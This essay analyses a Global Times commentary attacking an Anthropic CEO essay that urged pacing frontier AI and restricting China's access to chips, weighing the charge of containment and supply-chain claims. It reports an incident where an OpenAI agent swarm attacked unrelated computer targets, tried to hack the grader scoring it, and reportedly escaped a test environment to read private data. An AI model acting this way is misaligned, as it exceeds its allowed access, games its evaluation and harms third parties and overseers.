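# Chinese state media on US AI safety advocacy as containment, and whether the AI supply chain can exclude China

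## The September 2026 dispute and the terms needed to follow it

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked AI companies and governments to slow the improvement of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) and asked the United States to make it harder for China to build them. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, replied with an editorial within two days. According to *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" against China that only looked like a statement about safety. It added that excluding China from global AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of AI and the world's trial-and-error costs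 (the money, time and accidents involved in failed attempts before a method works).

The editorial makes an accusation about Amodei's motive and a prediction about the consequences of the measures he wants, and a reader can accept one without the other. Amodei might believe what he wrote about safety even if his measures would make AI more dangerous, or he might be seeking an advantage for his company or country and still be right about the danger. The accusation is one of containment, which means a policy intended to stop a rival state's power from growing, not one that merely has that effect. The prediction concerns the AI supply chain, which is everything needed to build and deliver AI, from minerals and electricity through chips and data centres to finished applications. Excluding China from it can mean denying China inputs, refusing inputs from China, or leaving China out of rule-making.

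### Why Amodei wants a slowdown

The essay came out at the end of a turbulent week, whose events Mok (2026) traces in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was correct about the fears inside the company. Hubinger estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

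Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing course. One, he writes, is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei thinks that, unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

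Amodei's other reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack into the "grader" that scored its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, though he doesn't present this as a calculation. He doesn't treat the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including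 at Anthropic.

Loss of control, a phrase both Amodei and the Global Times use, means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The imagined botnet is an example, because no operator could switch off software that had spread itself across other people's machines around the world. The Hugging Face incident fell well short of that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up essay that November, Amodei (2026) wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. All of these depend on whoever builds the model, so the practices of Chinese developers matter to the argument as much as those of American ones.

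### What he asks of companies and governments

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says it means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and that third parties confirm they have done so, but not that training or technical progress halts. A company might finish one model and hold off on a stronger one until outside testers had examined how it trained the first. In a series for the blog Noahpinion, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has discussed whether recursive self-improvement justifies slowing frontier development.

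He thought earlier proposals of this kind made little sense. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, he writes, models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying. If a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

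The plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access of the kind an employee has. The evaluators, from organisations such as METR, check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, and he wants governments to require it of the others.
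- Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of such coordination are legally difficult, he notes, and would need government support.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

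Amodei's competitors backed him within hours. According to an Axios timeline that Mok reproduces, the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had absorbed the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but said the details needed work. Mok remarks that the messages almost seemed coordinated, and that the men had large financial and political interests at stake besides safety. Their posts, as he reproduces them, endorse slowing down but do not mention the measures against China. On 14 September, The Straits Times reported, President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger and said he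 wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins".

### What he asks concerning China

Amodei says American companies' slowdown should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian states, by which he chiefly means the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If American companies slow by more than that, he argues, projects associated with the party will pull ahead. Those projects would then run the alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and even if they avoided harm, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

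To illustrate the ceiling with hypothetical numbers, suppose American companies are eight months ahead. They can then slow down by at most eight months before Chinese projects overtake them. If restrictions on China extend the lead to eighteen months, the companies can slow down by up to eighteen. The restrictions therefore determine how much slowing the plan allows, at least until China agrees to slow down too. The ceiling may be low. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the American lead in research and development is only a few months, well under the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

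Critics have challenged the premise that a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. Shultz objects that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China do not care about alignment, and that the claim about American companies "carefully preventing" such risks is untrue. Amodei's essay supports the second objection, because he had just described one serious failure at OpenAI and admitted to lesser ones at his own company. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would give a country military domination when it would still have to build the drones.

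Amodei recommends that the United States protect its lead by selling China neither AI chips nor the equipment for making them. The reason is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that compute meant hundreds of thousands of AI chips gathered together, and soon millions. He said that compute was the only area where China lagged meaningfully, and that China was also investing heavily in energy and talent. Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient in developing frontier models in a May 2026 policy paper. Parrack puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. If compute matters that much, and China cannot yet make enough advanced chips at home, then refusing to sell it chips or chipmaking equipment would restrict China where it is weakest.

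Amodei also wants a crackdown on unauthorised distillation by companies in authoritarian countries. Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which uses these terms, notes that the practice is fairly common in the industry. The disputed cases are large-scale and concealed. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude and of improving their own models with the results, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai. Anthropic presented this as a threat to national security. Shultz thinks it is a commercial concern, and both can be true: a rival that learns cheaply from Claude takes business from Anthropic and also narrows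 the lead that Amodei's ceiling depends on.

His last request is for stronger security at the AI companies. A trained model consists of its weights, or parameters, which are numbers set during training. A thief who copied them would have the model without the cost of developing it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. ChinaTechNews.com ranked K3 above most American offerings, although Moonshot acknowledged in its technical report that K3 trails the strongest closed American models. By then people in the industry were accusing Anthropic of turning the Trump administration against open models. Amodei answered that he objected to selling chips to China, not to open models.

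He writes that the measures, if the United States carries them out well, would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", the period in which he expects AI to matter most geopolitically. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes the sentence in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), which relays a Global Times report. The passage gives his Chinese critics their strongest material because in it he presents slowing China as the means to a larger American lead. The same report also includes his acknowledgement that pacing worldwide will need China's cooperation. The day after the essay appeared, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

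### American chip controls since 2022

Export controls are government limits on selling specified goods or technology abroad, and the relevant ones here are the American licensing rules for advanced chips. From October 2022 companies needed a federal licence to ship cutting-edge chips to China, which Washington would refuse by default. In 2024 the Biden administration added high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, along with more chip-making equipment and software tools, as the Fudan professor Cai Cuihong recounts in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). In December 2025 Trump loosened the rules by letting Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, sell its advanced H200 processors to approved Chinese buyers. The Commerce Department moved to case-by-case review, and the administration negotiated a 25% share of the revenue. By November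 2026 policy was tightening again. Pensalwar (2026), in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, an opinion piece whose co-authors include Jeffrey Sonnenfeld of the Yale School of Management, reports a new Commerce rule restricting Chinese access to rented American chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson was backing a bill to tighten controls on hardware exports, which was still pending at the start of December.

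When Amodei wrote in September, he was asking Washington to reverse a policy only nine months old. The rule on rented chips addresses a gap that a ban on sales leaves open, because a Chinese company can rent time on a chip in another country and use it over the internet. Megaspeed, a data-centre operator based in Singapore, rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026). Investigators have also looked into whether Megaspeed's chips ended up in China itself, which the company denies. Pensalwar et al. put the value of restricted Nvidia chips now in Chinese hands at $10 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 1 December that the company had broken no trade laws.

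### How much weight a Global Times editorial carries

The Global Times is a nationalist tabloid owned by the People's Daily, the official newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Committee. The Chinese edition, *Huanqiu Shibao*, dates from 1993 and is written for domestic readers. The English edition started in 2009 and is written for foreign readers. The two editions share some but not all of their content, so a statement in the English edition may be meant mainly for an overseas audience.

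In Chinese politics, a text's authority depends heavily on who issues it. A speech by Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary and the country's president, can set policy. A ministry statement gives the government's position, and a People's Daily editorial is a guide to the leadership's views. A Global Times editorial ranks below all of these and commits no official to anything. But the party supervises the paper, and its editors could not keep printing a line that the leadership rejected, so the editorial is fair evidence of what Beijing is content to have people read.

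The editorial denounced a "silent AI Cold War" in the same month that, according to Reuters' sources, the American and Chinese governments planned to discuss the safety risks of frontier AI. The sources said the subject might come up when Trump met Xi on 24 September. The paper's hostility to Amodei is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese negotiators would accept.

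## What the Global Times commentary argues, step by step

The Chinese text was online less than twenty hours after Amodei's essay. Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026), a copy on the news portal Sina that credits the Global Times, went up in the early evening of 13 September. The headline means "Targeting Chinese AI! America's 'tech right' brings out a Cold War script". "Tech right" usually refers to Silicon Valley supporters of Trump. The writer, whom the copy doesn't name, never explains why the label fits Amodei.

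The piece has five short paragraphs. In the first three the writer describes the essay as a seemingly "rational" statement that hides "containment clauses" (遏制条款) against China. The summary of Amodei's plan is fair in outline. He would first "choke" China (卡脖子, literally "seize by the neck") to widen the gap, then seek a joint slowdown with it on certain conditions. The writer lists the measures on chips, distillation and the theft of model weights. Nearly all of the argument is in the last two paragraphs, and it has six steps:

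1. AI risk is real and shared. Fast development has "indeed" brought safety risks and a loss-of-control crisis, "a global problem facing all of humanity".
2. The proposal's "true purpose" is to contain Chinese AI through technical barriers and a monopoly on rules, to protect Washington's hegemony, and to keep China out of "the global AI governance system".
3. China is "one of the largest and most open suppliers" in the global AI ecosystem. Its AI capability is therefore no longer "a variable that can be 'excluded'".
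4. "Forcibly severing" the world's AI industrial and innovation chains, and shutting out China and its companies, would greatly raise the trial-and-error costs of AI development everywhere.
5. The same split would greatly raise the "hidden danger of loss of control" (失控隐患).
6. "Controlling the pace" in this way has therefore "already lost its meaning".

The industrial chain (产业链) is the series of businesses that runs from raw materials to finished products, and the term is close in meaning to "supply chain." The innovation chain (创新链) runs from basic research to commercial use. "Controlling the pace" translates the writer's Chinese term for what Amodei calls pacing.

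### Which steps the writer argues for

Most of the commentary's evidence is for its claim about Amodei's purpose. The writer cites the three measures, the order of the plan (choke first, negotiate later) and its similarity to Pax Silica, an American initiative to build AI supply chains with partner countries. This is decent evidence that the plan would hold China back. It is much weaker evidence for the charge that Amodei wants to exclude China from governance, because the writer has just reported that he wants to negotiate with China.

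Some Chinese critics worried instead that China would be drawn into an AI slowdown on unfavorable terms. Li Yuhua's *美国AI减速论暗战背后，又为中国设下“鸿门宴”* (2026), republished by the technology site Huxiu, describes the slowdown as a "Hongmen banquet", after a feast in 206 BC at which the guest's life was in danger. Li argues that China must either join or be blamed for refusing its share of responsibility. If the slowdown relies on model tests, compute monitoring and outside verification, Li expects American industry standards to become the template for international rules and limit China's room to catch up. This objection to the terms of joining is hard to reconcile with a complaint that Amodei wants to keep China out.

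The writer does not argue that AI risk is real, and doesn't need to against Amodei, who agrees that it is. But the phrase "loss-of-control crisis" blurs a distinction that Zheng Youde (2026) draws in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a column on how China and the United States could cooperate against loss of control. Zheng treats it as an observed fact that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in the Hugging Face incident and read private data. Zheng treats whether agents would do the same in ordinary use, and how much damage would follow, as a judgement about risk, and whether to halt research as a policy choice.

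The writer gives no figures for China's size and openness as a supplier, but the paper's reporters supplied some within days. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) put the cumulative downloads of Chinese open-source models at more than 10 billion. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) cited a Hugging Face report in which Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the platform, more than the American share, and added that Alibaba's Qwen models had over 113,000 derivatives. These figures cover only one layer of the supply chain and don't measure how dependent anyone is on Chinese minerals, components or machinery.

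The writer makes the claims about cost and control in a single sentence and gives no reason for either. Other Chinese authors come closer to giving one. In *智能新时代，缘何固守博弈旧思维？*, an article on why countries cling to old rivalries in a new age, Li Yan (2026) writes that leaders and latecomers alike are still feeling their way along an unknown track. Li heads the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank.

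That observation can support the cost claim. Suppose there are ten possible methods and only one works. Two programmes that share their results will make at most nine failed attempts between them, while two that share nothing could make eighteen. How far this applies to AI depends on how much American and Chinese developers share now, since rivals within one country also hide their failures from each other.

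On control, Li Yan writes that rules made by one country or one bloc would fragment governance and "magnify systemic risk", presumably because a danger that crosses borders would get through the gaps between two sets of rules. Zheng argues that if the two countries learned from each other, they would need less trial and error in governance. That would mean fewer failed regulations, whereas the saving described in the Global Times commentary is in the development of AI itself. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, adds that declaring a winner would not make shared risks disappear. That is a reason to think the risk is shared, but excluding China could still leave it the same size.

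### What the conclusion needs

The conclusion doesn't depend on Amodei's motive, since a ban on chip sales would have the same effects on cost and control whatever his reasons for proposing it. Even if the accusation against him were false, China could be an indispensable supplier, excluding it could be costly and dangerous, and pacing could become pointless.

Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, makes a weaker accusation than the commentary but keeps the rest of its argument. In *胡锡进：阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼*, a post whose title describes the slowdown as a cage for Chinese AI, Hu (2026) accepts that Amodei wants to remove real risks but thinks he also hopes to restrain China. Hu calls this second aim public, while the commentary describes it as hidden.

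Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, offers an explanation for the search for hidden aims. She writes that political analysts in Beijing look to balance sheets and polls to explain what American executives do, and often miss sincere conviction. At a conference in Seoul, she told a Chinese attendee that Amodei simply believes democracies should dominate a decisive technology, but the attendee found the idea almost too simple to take seriously.

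Higher costs don't lead to the conclusion by themselves either. Amodei wants frontier AI to develop more slowly, and raising the cost of development slows it, other things being equal. Someone who favours pacing could therefore agree that costs would rise and welcome it. The claim becomes an objection if the harm includes accidents, or if safety research is what becomes more expensive, but it is then a claim about control.

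The argument therefore depends mainly on the danger of losing control. The slowdown is meant to reduce this danger, so if excluding China increases it, the plan is at least partly self-defeating. Whether the plan is still worth having depends on the size of the increase. As a made-up example, the chance of disaster might be 10% without a slowdown and 6% with one. If excluding China adds one percentage point, the total is 7% and the plan is still worth having. It loses its point only if exclusion adds four points or more. The writer claims that exclusion would "greatly" (大幅) increase the danger, but gives no estimate to show that the increase would be large enough to cancel the slowdown's benefit.

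The argument is also missing a step. The warning about cost and control applies to anyone who severs the industrial and innovation chains and shuts out Chinese companies. Amodei's three measures are much narrower. They would deny China chips, chipmaking equipment and access to American models, but they don't require anyone to stop buying Chinese minerals, for example. The writer needs to show that the measures amount to severing the chains or would lead to it, and the only hint of how is the comparison with Pax Silica.

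The words "in this way" (这样的) also limit the conclusion to a slowdown that excludes China. Someone could accept all six steps and still support a slowdown that included China.

### How the wording changed

A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times called the piece an editorial. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web, describes it as a commentary that circulated on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. "Commentary" is the safer word, because the Global Times labels its formal editorials 社评 and Beijing Daily's copy of the piece has no such label. If it is a commentary, it deserves a little less weight than an editorial.

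Stan also writes that China's commerce ministry condemned Amodei's essay. But according to the Global Times article she links, the ministry made its remarks on distillation several days before the essay came out, so they were probably not a reply to it.

The English version from Reuters loses part of the argument. It translates 遏制 as "curb", which is a possible meaning, but the word is also the standard Chinese term for Cold War containment, so English readers got a milder accusation. Reuters also replaces the industrial and innovation chains with "global AI innovation", which drops the industrial half and makes exclusion sound like a matter for researchers. It omits China's standing as a supplier and the conclusion that pacing becomes pointless, leaving a general warning about excluding China with no clear link to the slowdown. The News International's *China state media slams Anthropic's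 AI slowdown call as 'Cold War' strategy* (2026) repeats the editorial label and most of the same phrases, so its agreement with Reuters is weak evidence of what the Chinese text contains.

The Chinese commentary accuses Amodei of serving Washington's hegemony, but Global Times' own English articles shift the accusation to commercial self-interest. In its report of 14 September, a separate article and not a translation, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says Amodei wants to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage as Chinese open-source models improve. The Global Times investigation of 18 September gives the ulterior motive as "maintaining market dominance". A company can protect its sales without containing a state, so evidence for one charge may not support the other.

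That investigation also quotes Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who repeats the sentence about China as a supplier almost word for word. But Wang calls China "the world's largest and most open supplier", while the Chinese original includes "one of" (之一). His version is much harder to defend, because China would have to rank first in both size and openness. China is far behind the United States in compute, but it leads in downloads on Hugging Face, and Wang may have meant only open-weight models, which he goes on to discuss.

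### Three readings of "cannot be excluded"

The Chinese verb 可以, like the English "can", covers both ability and permission, so the original wording doesn't settle whether the writer meant that excluding China is impossible, too costly or unwise.

If the claim is that China cannot be excluded, it is true of some things and false of others. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that has already been downloaded. But a government can refuse to license chip sales, as Washington did from 2022, and a group of countries can write rules without inviting China. The writer accuses Amodei of wanting exactly that, then warns of what would happen if somebody severed the supply chains, which would be a pointless warning if nobody could. Li Yan claims more modestly that closed-off technology blocs can only delay the spread of technology, and only in part. Li means this as a criticism, but a delay of a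 few years is roughly what Amodei is asking for.

On the second reading, other countries could exclude China, but the cost would be too high. That cost depends on who takes part. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, the research firm Rhodium Group argues that the United States can match China's scale only as part of a coalition. It proposes a market without China for key segments of the technology, large enough to give allied companies a reason to invest. A cost estimate that assumes the United States acts alone could therefore be far too high for a coalition, or irrelevant if no coalition forms.

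The commentary could also mean that excluding China is feasible and affordable but unwise, because it would leave everyone less safe. For instance, Chinese and American developers might stop hearing about accidents in each other's laboratories. This reading fits the commentary's conclusion best, though it adds little to the separate claim about loss of control. If excluding China were impossible, Amodei's measures would be futile, but they might only waste effort without making AI more dangerous.

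### What evidence would bear on each step

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI risk is real and shared | Agents escape controls in ordinary use, in several countries | Failures stay rare and do little harm outside the developer's own systems |
| 2. The true aim is to hold China back and keep it out of governance | Amodei would keep the restrictions even if China accepted limits that outsiders could verify | He would relax them in return for such limits, and wants China to help write the rules |
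| 3. China is too important a supplier to exclude | Buyers need many years, or very large sums, to replace Chinese inputs | Buyers have already switched quickly and cheaply |
| 4. Splitting the chains raises trial-and-error costs | Earlier restrictions led to duplicated research, delays and higher prices worldwide | Separate programmes found different methods, or only China bore the cost |
| 5. Splitting the chains raises the danger of losing control | Investigators trace accidents or weaker testing to broken contacts between the two countries | Safety research and incident reports keep crossing the border despite chip controls |
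| 6. Pacing with exclusion loses its point | Exclusion adds at least as much danger as the slowdown removes | The danger falls overall, even with China excluded |

The answers may also depend on the time frame. Amodei expects the next three to five years to matter most, and if he is right, harm that appears in ten years hardly matters. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter's critique of an Anthropic paper, disputes that a short window will decide the contest. It notes that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the later paper moved the date to 2028. The slow effects of exclusion matter more if the contest lasts longer.

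## What "containment" means and whether the slowdown proposal fits it

George Kennan, an American diplomat who had served in Moscow, gave containment its Cold War meaning in a July 1947 *Foreign Affairs* article signed "X". He thought Soviet leaders would push outward wherever they met no resistance, and he recommended "a long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". He expected Soviet power to break up or mellow if the United States kept this up long enough. Kennan cared mostly about where Soviet influence spread, and he later complained that Washington had turned a political idea into a military one.

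From 1950 the United States and its allies pursued an economic version of containment, working through a committee called CoCom to keep strategic goods out of the Soviet bloc. For part of that decade they withheld more goods from China than from the Soviet Union. CoCom's members wanted to slow the growth of their rivals' industry and armed forces. Refusing to sell AI chips is much closer to this policy than to Kennan's original idea.

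The Chinese word, 遏制 (èzhì), is looser than "containment". Officials also use it for curbing inflation or an epidemic. As a political accusation, it covers most of what the United States does to hold China back. In March 2023, five months after Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips, Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were carrying out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. Chinese officials also describe development as a right, so they can call a measure containment if it slows China's development, whatever its motive.

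In the stricter sense, containment depends on intent, which American officials usually deny. President Biden said in 2023 that he didn't want to contain China. But a year earlier, three weeks before the chip controls, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Enlarging a lead is containment only if a country does it by holding the other side back rather than by advancing faster itself.

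### Policies that resemble containment

Developing AI faster than a rival is ordinary competition. If an American company wins customers with a better model, its Chinese rivals lose sales but remain free to build a better one.

De-risking means reducing a country's own vulnerabilities. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, popularised the term in 2023 as an alternative to decoupling. A government de-risks, for example, when it finds a second supplier of minerals so that China cannot cut it off. Amodei's measures on chips, distillation and stolen weights restrict what China can get without reducing American dependence on China, so they are not de-risking.

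Non-proliferation is closer, because it also denies technology to others. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states (China among them) keep their weapons and promise to negotiate disarmament, while every other member forgoes them, whether friend or rival of the five. Amodei instead sorts buyers by political system, and would let France have the chips but not China. One of his requests, better security for model weights, does fit non-proliferation, because it keeps out any thief, whether working for Beijing or a criminal gang.

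Regulatory capture occurs when leading companies obtain rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. It benefits those companies, whereas containment benefits a state. A licensing scheme that only the largest laboratories could afford would be regulatory capture even if every laboratory in the world were American.

### What Amodei and Anthropic want

Amodei wrote that the restrictions would widen the American lead, which is strong evidence about the aim. Shultz reports that Amodei told CBS News shortly afterwards that he has "a hawkish position on China".

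His company had set out the same aim at greater length four months earlier. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper subtitled "Two scenarios for global AI leadership", describes two versions of the year by which the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the version Anthropic wants, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the lead is growing. In the version the company fears, Washington has done nothing, Chinese models trail by a few months, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres have spread around the world because of their low prices, especially in poorer countries.

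Some of what Anthropic recommends, such as adopting AI faster at home, is competition, but much of it isn't. Anthropic writes that tighter controls would lower China's "compute ceiling" and slow its AI advances, and that exporting American infrastructure now would deny Chinese AI the foothold it needs abroad. In the favourable scenario, Chinese AI companies compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". This combines both Cold War ideas, since it would limit how far Chinese AI spreads as well as how fast it improves. Anthropic adds that it objects to the Communist Party and not to the Chinese people, but that doesn't set the policy apart from containment, because Kennan's objection was likewise to the Soviet leadership.

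Anthropic also has safety reasons for wanting a US lead. It argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing, and that talks with China about safety go best when the United States is far ahead. These may be good reasons, but containing a rival to prevent a disaster is still a form of containment.

The best evidence that the proposal is not containment is that Amodei also asks American companies to slow down, whereas Kennan never proposed that the United States cut its own steel production. Slowing down uses up the lead that the restrictions are meant to enlarge, so someone who wanted only the largest possible lead would not propose it. For this reason, some Western critics complain that the plan helps China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes this argument, and *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy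 that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump made a similar accusation about the push for a slowdown. Beijing objects to the restrictions, while these critics object to the slowdown. If Washington adopted the restrictions without the slowdown, the Chinese complaint would be right about the outcome, even if Amodei never intended it.

Amodei's hope for an agreement with China does not rule out containment, since the United States signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union in 1963 and 1972 while containing it. In his November essay, he applauds the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which suggests he does not want to keep China out of AI governance altogether. But whether his proposal amounts to containment depends on whether a deal would end the restrictions. He summarises his third step as coordination with China "while also holding the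 line on export controls", which does not indicate that he would give up the controls in return for Chinese limits.

### What means and effects can show

Effects are poor evidence of an aim. If the price of memory chips doubled, Chinese laboratories would slow down, but nobody would have contained them. A containment policy can also fail. Anthropic says that smugglers have carried controlled chips into China and that Chinese companies train models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres, but neither changes the purpose of the controls.

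Effects do matter to how China reacts. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Chinese leaders in that position would focus on the size of the American lead, and an assurance about Amodei's motives would matter little to them.

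The means fit the charge of containment fairly well. Amodei would refuse to sell a rival chips and chipmaking equipment, and CoCom did the same with the strategic goods of its day. His defenders could reply that his list is far shorter and restricts one technology while ordinary trade continues, but Anthropic's own view of AI weakens that defence. The company expects frontier AI to shape the military balance and to speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials. If it is right, holding back China's AI holds back most of what makes a state powerful.

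### Two thought experiments

If China had no AI industry, Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, the faster pace of AI progress and the Hugging Face incident, would still apply. He could even ask for a longer slowdown, since no Chinese project could overtake the American companies. His November essay is mostly about laws for American companies, and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, complains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it hardly mentions international coordination. If the slowdown were meant to hold China back, the essay would probably discuss China more.

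Amodei would almost certainly still want the chip controls even if no AI system could ever escape its operators' control. He says that Chinese projects could dominate democracies militarily even if they avoided the alignment risks, and an AI that reliably obeys is more useful to a government that wants to repress its citizens. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reported that Anthropic asked the White House to tighten chip controls in March 2025. That was eighteen months before Amodei called for a slowdown, so the controls cannot have begun as a way to make a slowdown possible.

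Amodei would therefore have reason to support the slowdown even if China were not a factor, and the controls even if there were no danger of losing control of AI. The Global Times commentary is right that the plan includes containment of Chinese AI, but wrong to call the safety case a disguise for it, because Anthropic had been publicly arguing for the controls on national security grounds for well over a year.

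Neither experiment shows that the two halves are unconnected. Amodei may want the controls both for military reasons and because a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. If he would relax them in return for verified Chinese limits, they are partly a bargaining tool. If he wouldn't, he values the lead for its own sake.

### Safety advocates who disagree about China

Amodei counts chip controls as safety policy. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) listed them with transparency laws and data on AI's effects on jobs among the things that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had worked for. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, one of the two main sources of today's American controls is "compute governance", the idea that governments can manage AI by managing access to computing power. The idea appeals to safety researchers because chips, unlike software,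 are physical objects that inspectors can count, and only a few companies make the best ones.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who also worries about AI, agrees with Amodei about export controls but not with how he argues for them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, his response to an earlier Amodei essay, Mowshowitz doubts that "an aggressively adversarial framing" will lead to good outcomes.

Lifland would reverse the order. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard for an international agreement. He would look for ways to slow China down only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. He argues that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so even using the lead carefully cannot replace a deal.

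Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also want a deal but would pressure China to accept it. They argue that China will never sign an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should offer a mutual one and be ready to threaten China's trade if it refuses. A threat that ends when China agrees to equal terms isn't containment, even if carrying it out would hurt China as much as Amodei's controls do.

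Some people oppose the controls themselves. In *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025, the technology executive Alvin Graylin and the consultant Paul Triolo argued that restrictions had pushed China towards self-reliance and made it harder for the two countries to cooperate on shared dangers. The physicist Max Tegmark, who helped organise the 2023 call for a pause, objects to the race more than to the controls. In 2024 he called a plan for democracies to reach superhuman AI first a "suicide race", because the winner would be unable to control what they had built. Bauschard finds a related contradiction in the September essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes, when he turns to China, that the same systems will obey whichever government owns them.

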